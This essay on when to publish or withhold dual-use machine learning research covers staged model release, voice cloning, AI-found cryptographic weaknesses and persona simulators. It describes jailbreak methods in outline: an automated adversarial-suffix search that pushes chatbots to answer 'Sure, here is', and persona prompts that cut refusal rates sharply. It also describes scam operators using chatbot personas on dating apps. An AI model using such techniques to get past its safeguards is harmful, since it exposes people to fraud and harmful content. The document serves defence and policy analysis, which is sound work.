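A company could estimate the rate of misuse by having reviewers investigate a random sample of accounts, and publish the share they judged abusive and the reviewers' error rate. Sampling individual conversations would not be enough, because a reviewer who opened one of the dating-app chats would have seen what looked like ordinary role-play. The reviewer would have needed to see the studio's advertising or payment system to recognise the fraud.

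## Earlier disputes over publishing machine learning research

Investigators have not caught an operator using a published persona method, though they could easily have missed one, so persona researchers must decide what to publish without knowing how much misuse would follow. Other machine learning researchers have faced similar decisions since at least 2019, and some held work back.

### When publication helps attackers more

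*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing the same kind of result can reduce misuse in one field and increase it in another. Much depends on what attackers and defenders would know without the publication. Publishing a method adds little danger if attackers would soon work it out themselves or get it from one another, and a warning does little to improve safety when defenders already know about the problem.

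Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps a capable group that had nearly reached it, code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training.

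Defenders benefit from publication only if a fix exists and can spread. A company can change its own website in an afternoon, but changing the habits of a whole population takes longer.

Shevlane and Dafoe make this argument in words, but a rough formula shows how its parts interact. Let $a$ be the share of potential attackers who have a method and $d$ the share of targets with protection against it. Harm is then roughly proportional to $a(1-d)$. Publication tends to raise both numbers, from $a_0$ and $d_0$ to $a_1$ and $d_1$, and it reduces harm only if

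$$a_1(1-d_1) < a_0(1-d_0)$$

Whether publishing an attack method reduces harm can depend on how many targets the fix protects. Suppose publication raises the share of potential attackers who have the method from 20% to 60%, and 10% of targets would be safe without publication. If harm is measured as the share of attackers with the method multiplied by the share of unprotected targets, it starts at 0.18. If the weakness is in software and a patch protects 90% of targets, harm falls to 0.06. If the weakness is people's trust in a familiar voice and warnings protect only 20% of them, harm rises to 0.48.

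Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse. Their framework leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper might increase misuse somewhat and still be worth publishing.

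### Why software flaws are a poor model

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix it before telling the public. This works because the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own.

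Publishing research openly can cause trouble in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the building's locks with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths, who were used to keeping such weaknesses secret, called the researcher irresponsible.

Weaknesses in human trust are even harder to fix than weaknesses in locks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and few would want to stop because it is nearly always useful. A detector for artificial voices would have to monitor private calls, and it would flag some innocent ones. Warning everybody to be suspicious may also lead people to distrust honest callers and true information. The victims of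 romance scams were likewise behaving reasonably when they answered friendly messages.

Publishing a detector can also help the people it is meant to catch. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it, and used Grover's detector to filter the model's articles. The articles that passed the filter were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them.

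Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They support this with examples rather than measurements, so the questions their paper raises are more useful than its conclusion.

### GPT-2 and the value of waiting

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. At first it released only a small version and withheld the larger ones and the training data. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the company was concerned that people might use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI chose staged release, which means publishing a system in steps, with time between them to look for misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months.

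Critics disagreed about why withholding GPT-2 was wrong. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When he later defended the full release of his own team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them. Two master's students at Brown University trained and published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them also pointed out that publication delays in computer security often last only about a month.

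The students showed that people with their skills and computing resources could copy the model. In 2019, most people who might have wanted to post fake reviews had neither. As Shevlane and Dafoe argue, one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

OpenAI eventually released the larger models too, partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. That could mean the danger was small, or that nobody was well placed to see misuse, a problem that still affects company reports.

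The delay between release stages was useful only if people used the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits between stages, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. Without such a board, auditors might worry about losing access if they reported embarrassing results. Staging can also fail completely if the weights leak, as happened 12 days after Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service.

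### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

In 2021 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a drug-discovery company were invited to speak at a conference on arms control. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that such invitations often prompt speakers to consider how others could misuse their work. Urbina's team adapted software it normally used to predict new medicines and had it search for nerve agents.

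The software usually penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic, and the team made it reward them instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. The consistency reward that Abdulhai and colleagues used would need even less alteration, only a different character description.

The team published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, notes that nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not how toxic the molecules were. The chemist Derek Lowe doubted that the result would matter much to a poisoner, who could more easily make an existing nerve agent.

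The episode prompted work on prevention. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers how to share chemical datasets without making dangerous predictions easy, for example by adding noise to the sensitive part. Anyone who wanted to use a predicted poison would still have to obtain the ingredients, some of which are legally restricted, and synthesize the poison. Persona research has no such barrier, because a scammer can use a model's messages as they are.

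### Voice cloning

Voice cloning is the closest match to persona research, because it also imitates an identity and exploits trust. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, but did not release the model. Meta withheld its Voicebox system that June, citing the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to its Voice Engine, on condition that they had the speaker's consent. Letting approved people use a system under conditions, without giving them the system itself, is called structured access. OpenAI also added a watermark to the recordings and urged banks to stop verifying customers by voice.

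However, other companies were selling similar voice-cloning technology. ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public the same month Microsoft described VALL-E, and anonymous users were soon posting fake recordings of celebrities. In January 2024, a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned.

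Microsoft's release of VibeVoice, an open speech model, was also hard to reverse. Microsoft published the model in August 2025 and disabled the code within weeks because people were using it in ways the company had not intended, but others had already made copies.

Withholding VALL-E, Voicebox and Voice Engine probably prevented little fraud after early 2023, because fraudsters could use other companies' software. The advice to banks was more valuable because it protects customers whichever software a fraudster uses, and a few institutions can carry it out. It is harder to protect a grandmother from a call in her grandson's voice, or someone from a false friend who only sends text.

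### Attacks on chatbots

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, several of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published an automated way to get past chatbots' refusals. Their program adds a string of text to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps parts of the string, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The search needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on small open models. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models.

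The researchers told companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publication, then released the method and code. They argued that the technique was straightforward and that any determined team would have found it.

This followed the procedure for software flaws, but the companies had no real patch, and a few weeks' warning is little help when a fix needs years of research. They blocked the strings in the paper, but the program could generate new ones. In the formula above, publication raised $a$ at once and $d$ only slowly.

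The paper also helped defenders. It introduced AdvBench, the test set that Zhao and colleagues later used on their role-play models. Defenders also learned that the strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch many of them. A persona prompt is harder to filter because it reads like an ordinary request for fiction.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an unreleased model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one attack that weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

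On December 5, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

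This weakness has a good fix, unlike a weakness in human trust. Newer "post-quantum" encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, uses different mathematics and does not share the flaws. System owners can switch to it without knowing how the attacks work. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American systems, told operators of sensitive government networks which encryption methods to remove. The guidance gives attackers some idea of where to look, but it reveals far less than a full paper would.

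The switch is slow, though. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones, so others could find the same weaknesses before the switch is complete.

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued for caution in disclosing discoveries but against slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) points out that people trust encryption because it has survived attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. The joint statement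 cites her with approval, and withholding the methods is compatible with her position.

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government should make such decisions.

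Critics told Reuters that the plan was not feasible. Wheatley reports that clearances could stop foreign employees from continuing research they had started. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and questioned whether the NSA would use discoveries for defence or for spying. The limited warning has already led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to newer encryption and caused bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, to lose more than 20% of its value.

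### Where persona research fits

The table gives rough judgements of the five cases and of two kinds of persona release. "Ease of copying" means how easily others could reproduce the work if its creators withheld the details.

| Case | Ease of copying | Availability of a fix | Detectability of misuse | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Moderate; two students did it | Partial; platforms can remove accounts | Low | Moderate; outside research waits |
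| Toxic molecules | Easy to predict, hard to make | Partial; controls on ingredients | Higher once someone buys ingredients | Low; drug designers do not need the details |
| Voice cloning | Hard at first, easy once companies sold it | Good for banks, poor for families | Low during a call | Moderate; legitimate users wait |
| Chatbot attacks | Moderate for experts | Partial; new strings replace blocked ones | Fairly high for gibberish, low for fluent text | High; users overestimate safety |
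| Cryptography findings | Hard, but rivals are advancing | Good but slow | Low; reading intercepted messages leaves few traces | High; outsiders cannot check the danger |
| Persona prompts | Trivial | Partial; developers can train against them | Low; they resemble ordinary fiction | High; developers and users lose a warning |
| Persona weights and datasets | From easy to very expensive | Poor after release | Very low on a private computer | Moderate; others cannot test or reuse them |

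Keeping prompts secret achieves little. Suppose 90% of potential attackers could already write a good enough persona prompt, and publishing one raises that to 100%. If publication also raises the share of protected targets from 10% to 20%, then harm, measured as the share of capable attackers times the share of unprotected targets, barely changes, from 0.81 to 0.80. Secrecy would matter more for a prompt found by automated search, because few attackers would have thought of it.

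Weights and datasets vary more in how hard they are to reproduce. Withholding the synthetic dialogues that Abdulhai and colleagues generated would delay someone trying to reproduce them by only a few weeks. The persuasion predictor that Hackenburg and colleagues built is a much better candidate for protection, because reproducing it would require recruiting tens of thousands of people. Withholding it would also hinder honest researchers more, because they would have to do the same recruiting.

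Persona research most resembles voice cloning in what it exploits, but withholding a single persona model does less to prevent misuse. Good voice cloning once required specialised systems. The operators that Anthropic and OpenAI caught mostly needed a commercial chatbot and some instructions, so they would lose little if a university withheld its model.

### Openness and its limits

The best argument for openness is that it allows independent checking, which secrecy makes difficult even when everyone is honest. Nobody outside the companies and the government can judge whether the new cryptographic weaknesses pose no immediate threat. Survey researchers have the same difficulty judging Prolific's unreleased detector for AI respondents.

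Outsiders can check some claims without full disclosure. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered keys. The faster attack on reduced AES was harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim. Claims about personas are closer to the AES case. An outsider can talk to a model and see whether it stays in character, but cannot tell from that whether better training or a better prompt was responsible.

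Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers this sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions were good. Shevlane and Dafoe value openness because it gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are doing. In persona work, secrecy would leave knowledge with companies that profit when people enjoy talking to their characters.

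None of this requires researchers to release everything. They can release a withheld model later, but they cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, as Microsoft discovered. Letting more people examine a model is also of limited use if nobody can fix the problems they find. A paper can report how often a persona deceived people without including the persona itself.

Still, readers of such a paper have to rely on the tests its researchers chose. They learned how often the model from Abdulhai and colleagues dodged questions only from another team's interview.

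## Rules for publishing and releasing persona research

Persona researchers decide what to release and what to withhold mostly one paper at a time, with few shared rules. Their choices vary considerably, even between papers with similar risks.

### What eight papers warn of and release

*HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate a crowd of simulated people to suit a topic. A language model picks the traits that matter for the topic and sets how common each should be, given the traits already chosen. If 40% of the people discussing climate policy are under 30, and 60% of those have degrees, then 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the crowd should be graduates under 30. The program fills those places with real respondents from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and invents people where the survey has too few.

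In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) trained a small model to imitate users of X. They collected politicians' posts and nearly 18 million replies from ordinary users, then trained the model on the most active accounts. Training brought the model's English replies much closer to the real ones but helped far less in German.

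The table compares these two papers with six others. The eight papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common these choices are in the field.

| Researchers | Misuse or harm they name | What they release or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Readers mistaking consistent personas for real populations | Release code and synthetic data |
| Naous and colleagues | Text that detectors do not easily recognise, toxic language | Release weights, withhold processed data and scripts |
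| Chen and colleagues | Disinformation, false grassroots support, exploitation of vulnerable groups | Release code and dataset |
| Münker and colleagues | Propaganda, manipulative advertising, impersonation | Release code, withhold data and trained models |
| Jun and colleagues | Users steering immoral characters towards harm | Release code and a minimum of character data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attackers getting past safeguards | Release attack code and print the best prompts |
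| Zhou and colleagues | Impersonation, mass manipulation, fake research participants | Release a corpus and a finished model |
| Park and other researchers (interview-based agents) | Risks to the people interviewed | Open access to combined answers, reviewed access to individual ones |

Researchers who warned of serious misuse did not necessarily release less. Zhou and colleagues named several kinds of deception and made one of the largest releases. Chen and colleagues "firmly condemn" using their method to fake grassroots support and urge people to use it only for "analytical and benevolent purposes", though anyone can download their code. Such an appeal may influence a student choosing a project, but it won't stop a company that already runs a thousand false accounts.

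Abdulhai and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that someone might assume a consistent persona accurately represents a population and base a bad treatment or policy on it. They also advise against using the models directly in therapy or teaching without validation and human oversight. They do not discuss deliberate deception.

Where researchers held something back, it was often to protect the people they had simulated. Münker and colleagues call their method dual-use and acknowledge that the X users never agreed to have their style copied. Someone with the trained models could fabricate posts in those users' names. The researchers therefore published only code and aggregate statistics, and accepted that this makes their results harder to replicate. (Another part of the same paper still promises the datasets after acceptance.)

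Park and other researchers offer two levels of access to their interview-based agents. Researchers can freely obtain the agents' combined answers to a fixed set of tasks, but must pass a review to get individual answers to new questions. This structured access fits the purpose well because many social scientists need only the combined answers, while an impostor would need to imitate one person convincingly.

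Westwood and Gressel's team, who built deceptive agents on purpose, also kept back some of their working code.

A warning in a paper may also fail to reach the people who use the model. Naous and colleagues put their warning about detection in an ethics statement at the end of their paper. Microsoft, where several of them worked, offers the model, UserLM-8b, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model's page has a section on risks that covers slipping out of the user's role, invented requirements and inherited biases, but not deception or detection. Someone downloading the model is more likely to see that page than the ethics statement.

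### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a checklist with every paper in 2025 and rejected papers that lacked one. Researchers had to state in the checklist whether they discussed harmful uses of their work, and whether they had put safeguards such as usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters on models or datasets with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason, and "not applicable" if their paper posed no such risk.

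Zhang and colleagues, who used an automated search to find personas that lower refusals, answered "not applicable" to the form's question about safeguards. They explained that they would release the algorithm's code but no model, and that their data came from public sources. Yet they accept in their impact statement that malicious people could exploit the attack, and they print the most effective personas in full in the appendix. They also answered that the paper introduces no new assets, although the guidelines for that question mention code. The form allows such answers because it focuses on models and datasets, while the risk here comes from a few sentences of text and a search program.

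The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) requires a limitations section in papers for its main venues, but an ethics section is optional. Its checklist also covers potential risks and the intended use of anything the researchers create. The checklist would prompt the maker of a user simulator to write "for research", as Microsoft did, but would not require them to measure what else the simulator can do.

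Both forms have some value because they get researchers to think about misuse. But a reviewer can do little with a statement of good intentions, and could more easily check a refusal rate, a list of released files, or the date a developer received a warning.

### Test refusals before and after training

Suppose a university team has fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on 200,000 conversations between a telephone company's customers and its support staff. The resulting model simulates customers who are impatient, leave out details and change their minds, which makes it good at finding faults in support chatbots. The team wants to publish the method, the conversations and the weights.

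A rule on refusals would require the team to send the same harmful requests to the model before and after training and publish the refusal rate for each. This test takes few resources and could reveal a drop in refusals like the one Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. The team could then try a repair such as SaRFT or DASE before release.

The number of requests matters. If each version answers $n$ requests and refuses shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, the standard error of the difference is roughly

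$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If the refusal rate falls from 98% to 94% on a test of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the drop is unlikely to be chance.

For this simulator, though, a before-and-after comparison might be nearly useless. If the team started from a base model, as Naous and colleagues did, the model would have few refusals to lose. The team would learn more by comparing the simulator with the ordinary assistant from the same model family, which a user could otherwise download. It should also train a comparison copy on an equal amount of text without personas. Because the simulator has learned to ask for help rather than give it, it may answer a harmful request with another question, so the judge would need to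 record harmful content as well as refusals.

Teams could technically comply with the rule by publishing only an average, which would hide a bad result for a character like Freddy Krueger behind good results for characters like Queen Catherine. They could also train on the test requests. Requiring teams to publish the result for the worst-scoring character, on requests that someone else chose, would make both tricks harder.

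### Report misuse tests beside fidelity scores

Jun and colleagues already did a version of this for their strengthened villains. They used GPT-4o to judge the acting and Llama Guard for safety, so one model's biases could not determine both results. They did not test real requests for help with a crime.

The telephone simulator needs a separate test because a fraudster might use it to persuade support staff to change the email address on somebody else's account. The team could set up invented accounts and let the simulator try this on the company's chatbot and on human staff who have agreed to take part. The team would report the success rate beside the realism score. If the rate were high, the company could tighten its identity checks before anyone else tried this.

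Testing people takes time and an ethics review, which a small group may struggle to manage. A high success rate could also attract fraudsters to the model. The team could reduce that problem by publishing the rate and the kind of weakness, but not the successful conversations.

Researchers could most easily get around this rule by picking a test that the model is sure to pass. Reviewers could prevent that by asking for a test of the misuse that the researchers name. Chen and colleagues would then have had to test whether people mistake one of their generated crowds for a real movement, which is much more informative than condemning that misuse.

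### Separate terms for methods, data and weights

A method, a dataset and a finished model help different people, though researchers often treat release as a single decision. Training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors, or 908 processor-hours. At an assumed price of one dollar per processor-hour, a competent team could repeat the run for about $900. The team would also have to prepare the data, which Microsoft did not release because, it said, the paper describes the process in enough detail to reproduce it. Withholding the weights would therefore have delayed such a team by a few weeks at most.

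People who can't train a model gain much more from the finished weights. Liodon AI's *UserLM 8b imatrix GGUF* offers compressed copies of Microsoft's model, which store each weight with fewer bits. One takes up 5.73 gigabytes and needs about 7 gigabytes of memory, so it would run on many home computers. The page showed 576 downloads in a month, compared with 3,467 for the original, whose page linked to 21 compressed versions. Microsoft promises to update its own page if it learns of undesired behaviour, but it cannot update copies published by others.

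The written terms were not much of a barrier either. Microsoft describes the model as a release "for research purposes" and advises against commercial use without further testing, but one version of its documentation lists the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Under that licence, the research purpose is only a recommendation, and a company could ignore it without breaking any condition. A stricter licence would restrain law-abiding companies but would do little to restrain scammers.

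The telephone team could publish its method and code, replace the customers' conversations with synthetic ones, and run the simulator as a hosted service. Developers would connect their chatbots to it without receiving the weights, and the team could close the account of anyone who misused it. Researchers who needed to study or modify the model itself could apply for a copy.

A hosted service costs money for as long as it runs, and some honest users, such as companies with unreleased products, will not want to connect those products to a stranger's server. Reviewing applications for the weights also takes work. If 3,467 people applied each month and each application took 20 minutes, reviewing would take about 1,156 staff hours a month, or seven full-time reviewers. The actual number of applications would be much lower, because some downloads are automatic or repeated and people who are only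 curious would be less likely to fill in a form. But even a tenth of that work is too much for most university groups, so a funder or a site like Hugging Face would have to do the reviewing.

Applicants for gated release can lie about who they are, and once one approved user leaks the weights, access can no longer be restricted. Gated release is therefore worthwhile mainly for models that would be expensive to reproduce or impossible to rebuild without private data. The telephone simulator is impossible for outsiders to rebuild because they don't have the company's conversations.

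### Tell developers before publishing an attack

The persona search by Zhang and colleagues was a good candidate for a short delay before publication, because some defences worked at once. A reminder not to adopt a bad persona raised GPT-4o's refusal rate for AdvBench requests under attack from 0.8% to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 1.3% to 5.0%. A few weeks' notice would have given OpenAI time to try this and other defences. The researchers' impact statement calls the publication "responsible disclosure" but does not mention telling any developer first.

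A long delay would have achieved less, because anyone who had the idea could have repeated the search in an afternoon. It took four and a half hours with one graphics processor and paid access to the target model.

The warning also needed to reach more than one company. A persona that the search found on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals on one benchmark from 90.9% to 18.6% in GPT-4o and from 87.6% to 37.1% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases, with a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who investigate them in good faith, and shared channels for sending a report to every affected company. The legal protection matters because testing an attack can break a company's terms of use, and a researcher who fears losing an account may keep quiet or publish without contacting anyone.

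Researchers could comply in name only by sending a notice the night before publication, and companies could abuse the rule by repeatedly asking for extensions. A fixed notice period, perhaps 60 days, would limit both, but it would do little for open models that people have already downloaded.

The telephone team has no attack to report unless its tests find one, for example if the simulator overcomes an assistant's refusals by persisting. But it should also consider the people who try to detect AI text. Sending a detection company a sample of the simulator's messages before release would take almost no effort. Naous and colleagues already knew whom to contact, since they thank Pangram for free use of its detector.

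### Ask people before imitating them

Münker and colleagues argue that researchers cannot avoid the consent problem by inventing people. Researchers need data from real individuals to show that a simulation is realistic, and a simulation that passes this test is close to a copy of those individuals. The argument is sound for imitating particular users but less compelling for simulating a population, because researchers can check totals without keeping a model of each person.

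Claims that personas come only from aggregate data need checking. Chen and colleagues write that their agents come from statistical patterns and do not reproduce identifiable individuals. But when the survey contains enough matching respondents, their program puts those respondents' records directly into the simulated crowd. The records are anonymous, so the risk to any one respondent is probably small. Their comparison with real crowds is more delicate, because they had GPT-4o guess the age, income and social class of social media users from their posts, including people taking part in discussions about disability. None of this is impersonation, but many of those users would probably be surprised to learn of it.

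Requiring consent from everyone whose words enter a training set would end most of this research, since nobody can contact everyone who wrote 18 million replies. It would also bias the results, because people who agree to be simulated may differ from those who don't. A narrower rule would require consent whenever a model imitates a particular person closely enough for others to recognise them. Jun and colleagues similarly write that adapting their personas to real individuals would need explicit consent and stronger protections. For larger groups, researchers could remove names and give people a way to withdraw.

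Few customers who heard that the telephone company records calls "for training purposes" would have taken this to include training a model to simulate customers. The team should ask new customers for permission to use their calls in this way and leave out the calls of those who decline. It should also remove names and account numbers, then give the simulator the opening words of real conversations to see whether it completes them with someone's private details.

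A consent rule is easy to evade by calling the copied person "fictional", as Muse did with its version of Vanniall. Operators like those who copied an Iranian activist from his Telegram posts will ignore the rule. It mainly protects people from researchers and companies, who are the most likely to follow it.

### Publish a detector with a human-like simulator

Naous and colleagues called for detectors that recognise simulated users but did not supply one. The makers of a simulator are well placed to build one, because they have the real messages and can generate as many simulated ones as they need. If they released a detector with the simulator, survey companies and support desks would have something to start from.

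How useful it would be depends on how rare the false messages are. Let $s$ be the share of messages that come from the simulator, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human messages that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged message is really false is

$$\frac{sd}{sd + (1-s)f}$$

Suppose one message in 200 comes from the telephone simulator, and the detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of messages from real customers. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 45 from the simulator and about 100 from real customers, so roughly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The company could reasonably respond to a flag by asking for another proof of identity, but not by hanging up. Support messages are also often short, so judging a whole conversation would work better than judging a single line.

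As with Grover, someone could use a public detector to discard the messages it flags. If the detector misses one in ten, they need to generate ten messages on average for each one that gets through, which takes very little compute.

Keeping the detector private and letting approved organisations send it messages would slow this down, but, as with Prolific's tool, outsiders could not check its errors. The telephone team could let an independent group measure and publish the error rates. It would also have to keep updating the detector, and university projects tend to end when the grant does. A two-year-old detector that nobody maintains could be worse than none if a company still trusts it.

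### Laws that apply where the persona is used

Publication rules do not bind an operator who never reads a paper, so some protection has to apply when people talk to the persona. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems for talking directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts many open-source systems, but not from the duty to inform people.

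The telephone team would have few obligations under this law while its simulator only talks to chatbots in a laboratory. A company that built the simulator into a product for talking to the public would have to disclose it. If the company tested the simulator on human support staff, it would probably have to tell them too, which would spoil a test that depends on their not knowing.

New York and California have laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's has applied since January 2026. It requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the companion is human, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Both states also require companion services to have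 a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. It also restricted training on users' conversations without their separate consent, which would affect anyone building a simulator from a companion app's records.

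These laws fit the dating apps that used Claude fairly well, because the studio hid that its personas were automated. But authorities can only enforce a duty to disclose this against a company they can identify and reach, so it would have little effect on a scam centre in Cambodia whose workers pose as lonely individuals. Companion laws also don't cover someone who uses a model to fill in surveys, because the model isn't anybody's companion. Survey companies have to rely on their own contracts and checks, and on ordinary fraud law.

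### If a short prompt is enough

A reasonable objection to these rules for researchers is that anyone can create a persona with a short prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) simulates survey participants by giving a small open model a demographic description and a few lines of instruction. Most of the operators whom Anthropic and OpenAI caught also used prompts. Delaying a paper on consistency training would not have stopped any of them.

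The objection is largely right for prompts, but prompting doesn't always achieve what training does. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their models of the persona at every step and regenerated replies when a model dropped its role, yet the personas were still often inconsistent. In one test by Naous and colleagues, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, kept to the role only 39% of the time and otherwise started answering its own question. UserLM-8b, which was trained to simulate users, kept to the role 94% of the time.

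That advantage may not last. GPT-4o is an old model, and Claude had little trouble staying in character on the dating apps. As commercial models improve, consistency alone becomes a weaker reason to restrict research.

Two other differences matter more for release decisions. When an operator runs downloaded weights, no company can see the use or close the account. An operator can also avoid that oversight by prompting an open assistant model, but the AI-text detector Pangram recognises the resulting text far more easily than text from UserLM-8b. Releasing the finished weights therefore gives operators who can't train a model text that is harder to detect than what they could get from a short prompt, and release terms still have some effect on these operators.
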